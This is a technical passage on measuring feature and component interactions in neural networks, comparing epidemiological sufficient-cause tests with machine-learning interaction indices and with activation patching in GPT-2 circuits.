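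When outputs are sampled, the result can depend on how the random draws in different settings are related, as in the Russian roulette example. Suppose a system draws a number between 0 and 1 and flags the message if the number is below the probability. If we reuse the same number for all four versions, Ada's pattern appears whenever the number is between 0.27 and 0.73, or about 46 per cent of the time. If the system draws a new number for each version, the pattern appears about 37 per cent of the time, even though the four probabilities are the same. We can repeat an occasion exactly here, which we couldn't do with the man with two guns, but the share of cases that needed both features still depends on how the software draws random numbers, which has nothing to do with the network.

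Yavuz's experiments suggest that the effect of a cut-off also occurs outside invented examples. They used questions that take two steps to answer. One is a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose first step leads to Simba. For each question and model, Yavuz selected 12 hidden units and tested all 4,096 combinations of changed and unchanged units. A changed unit was given the value it had when the model answered only the first step. The "causes" here are the changes to units, and the outcome is whether the model comes to prefer Simba to Scar.

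The changes were fairly close to additive on the logit scale. Yavuz measured the difference between the logits for the two answers and found an interaction above the chosen threshold in only 22 of 2,112 pairs of units. However, combined changes had about a fifth less effect, on average, than the sum of their separate effects.

The units look synergistic when the outcome is yes-or-no, that is, whether the preference reverses. Changing all 12 units reversed it in 28 of the 32 cases, and in 20 of those 28, no single unit was enough. For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest sufficient set had four units in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. If all but two units in such a set have already changed, changing both of the remaining units reverses the preference, while changing only one or neither does not. This is Ada's pattern, and it arises here because effects that are mostly additive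 must reach a cut-off before the preference reverses.

### Features that push both ways

The monotonic test assumes that neither cause ever prevents the outcome. There is usually no reason to believe this about a feature of a network's input, because weights can be negative and a feature can influence the output by many paths. For example, a link might raise the phishing score of a message from a stranger but lower the score of a newsletter.

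Networks learn such functions without difficulty. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks to compute logic gates. One was exclusive-or, where each input raises the output if the other is absent and lowers it if the other is present. Another was implication, which is 0 only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Its additive contrast is

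1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1,

so the monotonic test would report synergism in a network that gives an output of 1 even with neither input present.

We can check monotonicity in the contexts we run, but then we already have the four outcomes and don't need the test. For other contexts, a sample gives only an upper limit on how often monotonicity fails. If a link never lowered the output in 10,000 randomly chosen messages, we could be 95 per cent confident that it does so in fewer than about 3 in 10,000. That is reassuring for everyday mail, but less so if someone is writing messages to get past the filter.

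An engineer can guarantee monotonicity by allowing only positive weights and nonlinear functions that never decrease. Such a network can still compute "and" and "or", but not exclusive-or. For networks trained without this restriction, the general and singular tests are safer.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

The joint-unit, summing and blocking networks are easy to understand because we built them. With a trained network, researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* have to work backwards from the weights. They often look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts that reproduces a behaviour, and then for an interpretation, which is an algorithm the circuit carries out. For two input features, they hope to learn whether the network resembles the joint-unit design or one of the others.

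Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single explanation, using networks small enough to list every candidate. In one network trained on exclusive-or, they found 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced the same four-row table of outcomes, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They also worked in reverse, starting from an algorithm and searching for places in the network where it fits, and found 159 ways to match the two.

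Some of this ambiguity also arises outside neural networks. VanderWeele and Richardson describe an individual with three causes who has the outcome if exactly one of X2 and X3 is present, or if all three causes are. Two mechanisms cover the cases with exactly one of X2 and X3. To cover the case with all three causes, we can add a mechanism that needs X1 and X2, or one that needs X1 and X3. They show that both resulting sets of mechanisms fit all eight potential outcomes, and that neither set contains an unnecessary mechanism. We could build one network with a unit for X1 and X2, and a second network with a unit for X1 and X3 instead, and no experiment on the inputs would distinguish the two networks.

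Later work has mostly accepted that explanations are not unique but disagreed about how much this matters. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), interpretations can't be unique because each depends on a chosen level of abstraction. At one extreme, a circuit is an accurate but useless interpretation of itself. This dependence on the level of abstraction is similar to the way a sufficient cause interaction depends on the list of causes. The paper's proposed remedy is to ask when two interpretations are equivalent.

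*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) makes a more serious criticism. It concerns causal abstraction, a standard criterion that compares changes to an algorithm's variables with corresponding changes inside a network. If researchers can use arbitrarily complicated rules to match the variables to the hidden units, the criterion becomes vacuous. Restricting the rules avoids this but may exclude information that the network uses.

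Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They distinguish between an explanation that reproduces only the network's outputs and one that also matches its internal steps. By that standard, a description of the summing network would wrongly explain the joint-unit network, even though both networks compute "and". The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* goes further and claims that a successful network contains a unique ideal explanation. It argues that networks' success at predicting new data would be a miracle if their internal structure did not correspond to anything real.

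That argument gives some reason to expect a successful network to have real structure, but not to expect that only one explanation captures it. All 85 circuits were in the same network, which predicted its four cases perfectly. The two positions are compatible if the network carries out one computation and the usual criteria are too weak to identify it. Requiring an explanation to match the network's internal steps is stricter and may rule out many of the candidates.

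The problem also seems to occur in language models, not only in tiny networks trained on toy tasks. According to Yavuz's summary, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including a very sparse one in which no single connection is indispensable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the same premise as Méloux and colleagues, but reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Two circuits may therefore pass the usual tests and still differ in ways that a further experiment can reveal, as the summing and joint-unit networks did when we forced a unit's value.

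Yavuz searched each group of 12 units for alternatives, meaning two sets with no unit in common that could each reverse the model's preference alone. Alternatives existed in 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group reversed the preference. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model initially had only a weak preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz calls this result exploratory, having chosen the line between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data, but it is what we would expect if the effects are nearly additive. When the score starts close to the cut-off, a few units are enough to push it across, and the remaining units are more likely to include another set that can do the same.

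## Measures of interaction between input features

Researchers have their own measures of which features work together in a trained model, and seldom use the tests from epidemiology. These measures usually give each pair of features a score. Several of the scores are the additive contrast, or an average of it, under another name.

### Switching two features on and off

Most of the measures compare the actual input with a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a blank sentence or a blurred image. With f as the model's output, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, start from

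[f(both) − f(second only)] − [f(first only) − f(neither)].

Here "first only" means that the first feature has its actual value and the second has its baseline value. This is the additive contrast.

The Archipelago method computes the contrast twice for each pair, once with all the other features at their actual values and once with them at baseline. It divides each contrast by the sizes of the two changes, squares the results and averages them. Squaring stops a positive and a negative contrast from cancelling, but it discards the sign. For a yes-or-no output, a positive score could therefore come from any of the ten interdependent response types, including Eva's.

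Even if the contrast kept its sign, it would not show that the output needs both features. Suppose a film review scores 0 without the words "bad" and "awful", −2 with either one and −3 with both. The contrast is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1, although both words lower the score. It is positive because the first word lowers the score by 2 and the second lowers it by only 1 more. The Archipelago paper uses this pair of words, though not these numbers, to explain why its method uses the contrast only to detect interactions. To measure what a pair contributes, the method uses f(both) − f(neither), which is −3 here.

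### Averaging over the other features

In a model with many features, the contrast of a pair depends on which of the others are present. The *Shapley interaction index* averages it over every subset S of the other features, with the features in S present and the rest at baseline. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, credit the index to Grabisch and Roubens, who worked in game theory. For n features, of which s are in S, the index of a pair is

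the sum over all S of [s! × (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × (contrast with S present).

These weights give each size of subset the same total weight.

We can compute the index for the hidden unit that outputs 1 if x1 + x2 + x3 is above 1.5, whose inputs are a link, a password request and an unknown sender. For the link and the password request, S is either empty or contains only the unknown sender, each with a weight of 1/2.

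| Sender | Both | Link only | Password request only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| unknown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The index is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0, even though the unit needs both features whenever the sender is known. By symmetry, the other two pairs also have an index of zero. Archipelago would give each pair a score of 1, because it squares the contrasts before averaging them.

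This is the same cancellation as in the population that was half like Ada and half like Eva, with contexts in place of people. If the index is positive, the contrast is positive in at least one context. As with risks, this does not show that there is a context in which the output requires both features, unless the output is yes-or-no and we know that neither feature ever prevents a yes.

The contexts are also unusual because they are cut-down versions of a single message, so the index can't measure how common a pattern is in real mail. The related *Banzhaf interaction index* makes this problem worse for long texts because it gives every subset the same weight. Most subsets of a 256-word review contain about half the words, so almost all the weight falls on versions missing 100 to 155 words, and the contrast in the complete review has little effect.

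### Second derivatives

If the inputs are continuous, the mixed second derivative measures how quickly the effect of one feature changes as the other increases. For small changes in the two features, it is approximately the additive contrast divided by the product of the two changes.

Janizek and colleagues built their method, Integrated Hessians, on an earlier one called Integrated Gradients. The earlier method follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the slope of the output in the direction of each feature. Integrated Hessians applies this procedure to its own result. For an input x and a baseline b, the interaction of the first two features is

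(x1 − b1)(x2 − b2) × ∫∫ αβ f12(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ,

where f12 is the mixed second derivative and α and β run from 0 to 1.

For f = x1 × x2, with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 1, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The method counts the pair in both orders, which makes 1/2, and assigns the other half of the output to "main effects" of 1/4 for each feature. But neither feature has any effect without the other, and the additive contrast is 1. The results differ because the method's terms, including the main effects, must add up to the change in output from the baseline. A main effect therefore doesn't show that a feature could produce any of the output alone.

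A positive value means that the weighted second derivative is positive on average along the line. Any output that curves upwards as a function of the sum of two features has this property, including the risk from two small doses of the same poison. Upward and downward curvature along the same line can cancel.

A network made of rectifiers is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each rectifier with a smooth curve, log(1 + e^(βz)) / β, which is closer to the rectifier when β is large. The replacement can create an interaction that the original network lacks. In the earlier table, the contrast was zero when the context contributed 1 to the rectifier. With the smooth curve, it is about 0.11 at β = 1 and negligible at β = 10.

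In one example, DistilBERT, a small language model, rated the sentence "this movie was not bad" positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, while a simpler network rated it negative with 97.6 per cent confidence. Integrated Hessians assigned a positive interaction to "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the simpler network, such as between "movie" and "bad".

This plausibly explains why the models disagreed, but it doesn't show that DistilBERT's positive rating needed both words. The model might also give a positive rating with both words blanked out and with "not" alone. In that case, only "bad" without "not" would change the rating, and "not" would just cancel the effect of "bad". The monotonic test gave a false positive for this response type because its contrast is positive.

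Second derivatives remain in use. *H-Sets* (2026), for example, uses them to find groups of interacting features in image classifiers.

### Reading interactions from the weights

In earlier work, Tsang and colleagues scored pairs of features from the network's weights, without running the network on altered inputs. Two features can interact only if they meet at a hidden unit, so they looked for units where both have large weights. For each unit in the first hidden layer, their method takes the smaller of the two weights, ignoring signs, and multiplies it by the combined strength of the unit's paths to the output. The pair's score is the sum of these products over all units in the layer.

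The method was tested on networks trained on data from ten invented functions with known interactions. It ranked a randomly chosen interacting pair of features above a randomly chosen non-interacting pair about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the best rival method and 72 per cent for a traditional analysis of variance. In a network trained on Californian house prices, longitude and latitude had a high interaction score, as one would expect.

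The method finds candidates quickly, but a positive score shows only that both features reach a unit connected to the output. The score ignores the constant added inside each unit, so the joint unit in the phishing filter has the same score whether its threshold makes it compute "and" or "or". A network that keeps the features apart in its first hidden layer gets a score of zero even if it combines them in its second.

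Training can also produce misleading scores, because a network may use shared units to represent the separate effects of single features. To reduce this problem, Tsang and colleagues added a small separate network for each feature.

### "And" terms and "or" terms

Another approach breaks a model's output into terms, one for each set of features. The *Harsanyi dividend*, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, defines the term for a set T as

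I(T) = the sum over all subsets L of T of (−1)^(|T| − |L|) × v(L),

where |T| is the number of features in T and v(L) is the output when only the features in L are present. For a pair, this is the additive contrast with every other feature absent. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) gives a rule for building up larger terms: the term for a set plus one more feature is the set's term with that feature present, minus its term with the feature absent.

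For the unit with three features, the term for each single feature is 0 and the term for each pair is 1. The term for all three is −1 − 1 = −2, because the contrast of any pair changes from 1 to −1 when the third feature is present. If a message has all three features, the terms add up to 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, which is the unit's output.

The terms reproduce the output in this way for *any* function, so an exact match is not evidence of how a network computes. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) sets out to prove the substantive claim, that a few terms are usually enough for well-trained networks.

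A Harsanyi term can sometimes show that an output needs both features. If the output is either 0 or 1 and a blank input gives 0, the term for a pair of features can be positive only if both together give 1 and each alone gives 0, which is Ada's pattern. But researchers usually apply the method to logits or similar scores, where this argument fails.

The contrast is positive for "and" but negative for "or", so *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) introduces separate "or" terms. The "or" term of a pair is the contrast when every other feature is present, multiplied by −1 so that a plain "or" scores 1. In the three-feature unit, the link and the password request have an "and" term of 1 if we describe the whole output with "and" terms, and an "or" term of 1 if we use "or" terms instead.

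The outputs alone can't tell us which label is right, because

(x1 or x2) = x1 + x2 − (x1 and x2).

Adding two separate effects and subtracting an "and" gives an "or", so we can describe the same network either way. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out that "and" and "or" are both exclusive-or with single-feature effects added. They define an interaction as the variation that single features can't explain. If all four combinations of the two features are equally common, "and" and "or" have interactions of the same size and opposite sign.

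Researchers need a rule for choosing between the descriptions, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) explains the one this line of work uses. An algorithm splits the output into two parts, describes one with "and" terms and the other with "or" terms, and adjusts the split to leave as few important terms as possible. Preferring one term to three is reasonable, but the shortest description need not match the steps the network carries out.

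*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds that an input to a language model usually yields 50 to 150 interactions. It interprets "and" terms as combinations of words that act jointly and "or" terms as redundant evidence. Because these few terms closely match the model's output on masked inputs, it concludes that they are faithful "primitive inference patterns". The match supports the terms as a summary of the outputs, but it can't identify the pattern of inference inside a network, because the same single "and" term would perfectly match the outputs of the joint-unit, summing and blocking networks.

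### What counts as an absent feature

The baseline determines what "absent" means, and changing it can change the sign of an interaction. For example, a model might predict the rent of a flat by multiplying its floor area by a score for its location. Suppose the flat has an area of 50 square metres and a location score of 5.

| Baseline | Both actual | Actual area only | Actual location only | Neither actual | Contrast |
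|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| area 0, score 0 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| area 80, score 3 | 250 | 150 | 400 | 240 | −60 |

Both rows use the same model and the same flat. The interaction between area and location is large and positive when we compare the flat with nothing, but negative when we compare it with an average flat, because this flat is smaller than average. This is the same recoding problem as before, with numbers in place of presence and absence.

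The average flat is a more realistic baseline than a flat with an area of zero, but it makes the result depend on the other flats in the data. Janizek and colleagues find it hard to justify a single baseline, so they average over several from the training data. Contrasts with opposite signs can therefore cancel here as well.

To remove a word from a text, researchers commonly replace it with a marker for an unknown or hidden word. The model may then react to the marker itself, especially when half the text is missing. Researchers can instead fill the gap with something likely given the remaining words, but this may restore the information they wanted to remove. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that treating a feature as missing, conditioning on the remaining features, and intervening causally lead to different explanations. Only an intervention corresponds to the "setting" in a potential outcome.

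### Finding interactions in long texts

A text of 1,000 words has almost half a million pairs of words and over 160 million triples, too many to test one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that finds the largest interactions without listing them all. It assumes that only a few matter. The method runs the model on many masked versions of the text, choosing the masks with the kind of code that engineers use to correct errors in transmitted data. It then works out which interactions would explain the changes in output.

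SPEX expresses these interactions as Fourier coefficients. For a pair, the coefficient is

F = 1/4 × (the contrast averaged over all subsets of the other features),

which is a quarter of the Banzhaf index. It is therefore zero for every pair in the three-feature unit, although the coefficient for all three features together is 1/4. A researcher would correctly learn that the three features interact, but not that a link and a password request are both necessary when the sender is known.

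Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 questions about Wikipedia articles and 100 questions that required counting or arithmetic. They measured how well the interactions predicted the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text. SPEX predicted the outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that score each feature separately. In one example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

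*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) expresses caution about this last kind of evidence. SPEX produces combinations, whereas the human annotations form a flat list of relevant sentences, which can't show whether the model needed all of them or could have used any one. The developers also tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

SPEX also needs many runs of the model, about 20,000 to learn interactions among up to five features when there are 100 in total. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number about tenfold. It first fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then calculates the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' accuracy. On four datasets, with texts of up to 512 words, ProxySPEX's predictions were on average about 15 to 25 per cent better than those of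 a method without interactions.

ProxySPEX works best when features that interact as a group also interact in smaller groups, for example when three interacting words also interact in pairs. To check for this hierarchy, Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients and calculated how often the sets with one feature fewer were also among the largest. The rate was consistently above 80 per cent. However, this measure gives single features a full score whenever the constant term is among the largest coefficients. The three-feature unit scores exactly 80 per cent, even though its three-way interaction comes with no pairwise ones. Butler and colleagues report two other measures of hierarchy, and acknowledge that the trees perform worse on functions without it.

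If the trees predict the model's output badly, the interactions calculated from them may be wrong. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) estimates the trees' errors and uses them to correct the interactions where appropriate.

Butler and colleagues call an interaction "synergistic" if the features, or in one case study the training images, have a higher value together than the sum of their separate values. This positive additive contrast covers Ada's pattern but also the "not bad" pattern, so their use of the word is broader than Rothman's.

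### Predicting the output and explaining it

The developers can reply that the measures were never meant to do what these objections require. Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as an answer to the question "what combinations of inputs matter?" They leave how the model computes its answer to a later step, which their method is meant to support. By this standard, good predictions on masked inputs are the right test. ProxySPEX also found groups of features whose removal changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing the groups chosen by a method without interactions. Such groups may be all that someone needs to learn which parts of a document an answer depends on.

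The reply is fair as long as the conclusions stay within that aim. Kang and colleagues warn against over-interpreting the results, but their own case studies come close to claims about mechanism. In one, GPT-4o mini answered a version of the moral dilemma known as the trolley problem, altered so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words (the two instances of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever"). Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be over-fitted to the original problem.

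Sixteen more runs could test part of this hypothesis, one for each combination of the four words being present or absent, with the rest of the text intact. If the model gave the wrong answer only when all four were present, it would need all four to make that error in that context. The negative coefficient doesn't establish this, because it averages over thousands of texts with about half the other words missing.

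The other case study used a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball. Kang and colleagues found a positive interaction between the parts of the image showing the dog and the ball, and suggested on that basis that the model understood the two as interacting. But the experiment only blurred parts of the picture and never changed what the dog was doing. A model that responded only to the presence of both objects could have produced the same result. Testing whether the model detected the play would also require a picture of the dog asleep beside the ball.

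## Interaction between components inside a network

The joint-unit, summing and blocking networks flag the same messages, so researchers cannot tell them apart by experimenting on their inputs. Finding out how a trained network produces its output requires intervening on its hidden components. Researchers usually do this by *activation patching*, which replaces a component's value in one run with its value from another run. They can patch in two directions, and the difference between the two results is an additive contrast.

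### Breaking a component and restoring it

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". This is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", should lead to "Paris". We can use the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" as the output. The experiment then goes as follows:

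1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every component's value.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the values again.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, but overwrite one component with its corrupted value. This is *noising*, and the noising effect is the amount by which the output falls.
4. Run the corrupted prompt once more, but overwrite the same component with its clean value. This is *denoising*, and the denoising effect is the amount by which the output rises.
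5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other components.

In steps 3 and 4, the model recomputes everything that comes after the component, so later components can respond to the change.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre finds components that depend on the landmark, but not those that behave the same way for any landmark, such as components that detect a statement about a location. Using an Italian version of the clean prompt as the corrupted prompt would find components that keep track of the language. Setting a component to zero doesn't distinguish between these roles.

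Researchers often say that noising finds the components a behaviour needs and denoising finds those that are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. In their hypothetical circuit, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a hidden unit responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Corrupting either the head or the unit breaks the completion. Restoring only the head doesn't bring "Prize" back, because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring only the unit does. The unit's saved value already reflects both words, so this result doesn't show that the head is unimportant.

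### The component and its bypass as two causes

Let X1 be 1 if the component has its clean value and 0 if it has its corrupted value. The second cause, X2, is the component's *bypass*, meaning every path by which the prompt influences the output without passing through the component. The experiment then produces an output for each of the four combinations of X1 and X2.

| Run | Component | Bypass | Output |
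|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | clean | Y11 |
| denoised | clean | corrupted | Y10 |
| noised | corrupted | clean | Y01 |
| corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y00 |

The noising effect is Y11 − Y01 and the denoising effect is Y10 − Y00. Subtracting the second from the first gives

noising effect − denoising effect = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00,

which is the additive contrast. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the interaction between the component and its bypass. They derive it from mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate. In that field, the denoising effect is the *pure indirect effect* and the noising effect is the *natural indirect effect*. The *pure direct effect*, Y01 − Y00, is what the clean prompt achieves through the bypass alone. The three parts add up to the total:

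Y11 − Y00 = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction.

The interaction is not due to either route alone, just as cancers that require both smoking and alcohol are not due to either exposure alone. Reporting the noising effect as the component's own contribution attributes the whole interaction to that component.

Researchers usually can't produce the two mixed settings in people. One of them might require a person to exercise while keeping the body mass they would have had without exercise. In a network, researchers can produce each mixed setting with one run.

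With a yes-or-no output, the two directions can give opposite answers.

| How the output depends on the two causes | Y11 | Y10 | Y01 | Y00 | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| component and bypass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| component or bypass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| plain sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In Ada's "and" pattern, restoring the component does nothing because the bypass is still corrupted, but corrupting the component removes the output. In Eva's "or" pattern, restoring the component is enough to recover the output, but corrupting it does nothing because the bypass still works. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss one of the two patterns.

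The same experiment distinguishes between some of the phishing filters. Here the clean message contains both a link and a password request, and the corrupted message contains neither.

| Unit | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| joint unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| link unit in the summing network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| link unit in the blocking network | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An interaction between a component and its bypass differs from a component's response to two features. The joint unit responds to both features but shows no interaction, because nothing in its network bypasses it. The link units each respond to one feature but show an interaction, because reaching the output threshold also requires the password unit.

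### Why every part of a transformer has a bypass

Few components of a language model resemble the joint unit. Most language models are *transformers*, which carry information in a *residual stream*, a long list of numbers for each position in the text. In the usual design, each layer adds to the stream twice:

- stream after attention = incoming stream + outputs of the attention heads;
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of a block of hidden units.

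Attention heads and blocks of hidden units add their outputs to the residual stream without replacing it, so a change in the prompt can always travel around a component through a bypass. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the incoming stream and the other heads in its layer. For a block of hidden units, it is the stream to which the block adds its output.

The rest of the network receives only the sum of the component's output and its bypass. Whether the two interact therefore depends on what the later layers do with that sum. Suppose, to keep it to one number, that the later layers square it. The component raises the sum by 1 and the bypass raises it by 2, starting from 0. The interaction is

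3² − 1² − 2² + 0² = 4.

This equals 2 times the product of the two changes, where 2 is the second derivative of the square. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version for a stream of many numbers. The interaction is the change in the component, times the change in the bypass, times the average curvature of the later computation over the region between the four runs. It is zero if the prompt doesn't affect the component, if the prompt doesn't affect the bypass, or if the later computation only adds the two effects.

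The two poison tablets worked in the same way, since their doses added to one total and the dose-response curve produced the interaction. A component and its bypass can instead change different numbers in the stream, but the interaction alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

### How often the two directions disagree

If interactions were small in practice, it would hardly matter which way researchers patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by ranking components by each effect and computing the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical.

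The correlation reached 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between forms such as "is" and "are". It was only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on *indirect object identification*, where the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". It was 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the Greater-Than task, where the model is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. In these last two cases, a list of the most important components depends almost entirely on the direction of patching.

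Interactions were much rarer in networks made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer. The interaction was negligible in 99 of 129 such programs. Methods for finding circuits are often tested on compiled programs because their true circuits are known in advance. A method can do well on these programs without being tested on the interactions that cause trouble in trained models.

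### The heads behind an indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Early heads detect that one name occurs twice. *S-inhibition heads* then reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and *name mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output. *Negative name mover heads* make the right answer less likely.

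Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each corrupted prompt, new names replaced the old ones and no name occurred twice. The output was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. The labels in the table give each head's layer and number.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
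| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.991 | 0.794 |
| L5H5 | detects repetition | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth by noising. For L9H6, even the sign changes, because restoring the head and corrupting it both help the model. L5H5 shows the opposite pattern to L9H9, ranking nineteenth by denoising but second by noising. It signals a repetition, which is useless in a corrupted prompt that doesn't contain the right name, because the name movers have nothing to copy.

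Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the interaction as a finding in its own right instead of trying to eliminate it. A different corruption, which swaps key words for similar ones, nearly eliminates the interaction, and the noising and denoising rankings then almost agree. But L5H5 and the three other *induction heads*, which help to detect the repetition, then drop out of the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. Ranking by denoising alone also leaves out eight of the nine heads that handle repetition.

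### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* found *backup name mover heads*, which normally don't copy the name to the output but begin to do so when researchers knock out the regular name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of the two groups as inputs to an "or" gate. The compensation is usually partial. In work they cite on the "Hydra effect", later components made up about 70 per cent of what a removed component had contributed, so a component that contributed 1 logit would appear to contribute only 0.3.

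Noising therefore tends to underrate both the original heads and their backups. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction for each of them. These four rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising, so a search that keeps the top components by noising could easily miss some of them.

A negative interaction doesn't show which components a head backs up, though. If the four heads stood in for the name movers, each should have a larger noising effect once the name movers are broken. For three of them, the effect changed by less than 0.02. A different backup head, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were broken. The effect of L11H2 went from −0.36 to 0.24, so it stopped harming the answer and began to help. A single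 head's interaction score describes its relation to the rest of the network as a whole, and these changes appear only when researchers also break the name movers.

### Pairs of components

To study two components, we can run the clean prompt four times, with both left alone, the first corrupted, the second corrupted, or both corrupted. The additive contrast of the four outputs shows whether each matters more or less when the other is working. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues report this quantity with the opposite sign. The figures below are additive contrasts.)

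The contrast is positive for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that handles repetition, ranging from 0.004 to 0.503. This would be expected if the S-inhibition heads rely on the earlier repetition heads, because disabling one head in a chain reduces the additional damage from disabling another.

The contrast is negative on the Greater-Than task. In GPT-2 small, corrupting the block of hidden units in layer 1 lowers the output by 0.374, and corrupting the block in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate drops, 0.891, so the contrast is −0.216. Each block partly compensates when the other is corrupted, so testing one block at a time understates their combined effect.

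Two components can have a negative contrast without being backups for each other. S-inhibition head L8H6 and negative name mover L10H7 have a contrast of −0.63, but neither can take the other's place. L10H7 lowers the output by 1.25 when L8H6 is working and by only 0.62 when it isn't. The pair is more like the food and the medicine it blocks than like two exits from a building.

### Knocking out a whole circuit

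One way to deal with backup components is to patch components in groups, so that a component and its backups are patched together. But information can also bypass a whole group through the components outside it. The published circuit for identifying indirect objects has 26 heads, which leaves 118 outside it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the heads in the circuit, the heads outside it, or both.

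With the circuit intact, corrupting the outside heads lowered the output by 1.44, so these heads were helping. With the circuit corrupted, corrupting the outside heads raised the output by 1.08, so they had been pushing it towards the wrong name. The contrast between the two sets of heads is 1.44 + 1.08 = 2.52. In 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, corrupting every head in the model lowered the output less than corrupting the circuit alone.

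Interaction between components complicates a popular check on circuits, which is to remove the circuit and see how badly the model performs. The drop in performance includes any errors the remaining heads make without it.

The heads of this circuit have unusually distinct functions, which other researchers had already worked out by knocking out groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that where functions are spread across many components, the interactions will be mixtures that are hard to interpret. Effects also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its average. Researchers who measure interactions still need to test combinations, though the measurements may help them choose which ones.

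### Causes that no single change reveals

Redundant causes, which made it hard to say what had caused Ben's cancer, are also a problem in networks. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most methods for finding circuits change only one component at a time, so they systematically miss components that are each sufficient for the same effect.

Backup heads are a case of pre-emption, which is easier to investigate than overdetermination because researchers can knock out the components they have already found and see which others become important. In overdetermination, the redundant components all act at once, so researchers have no first component to start from.

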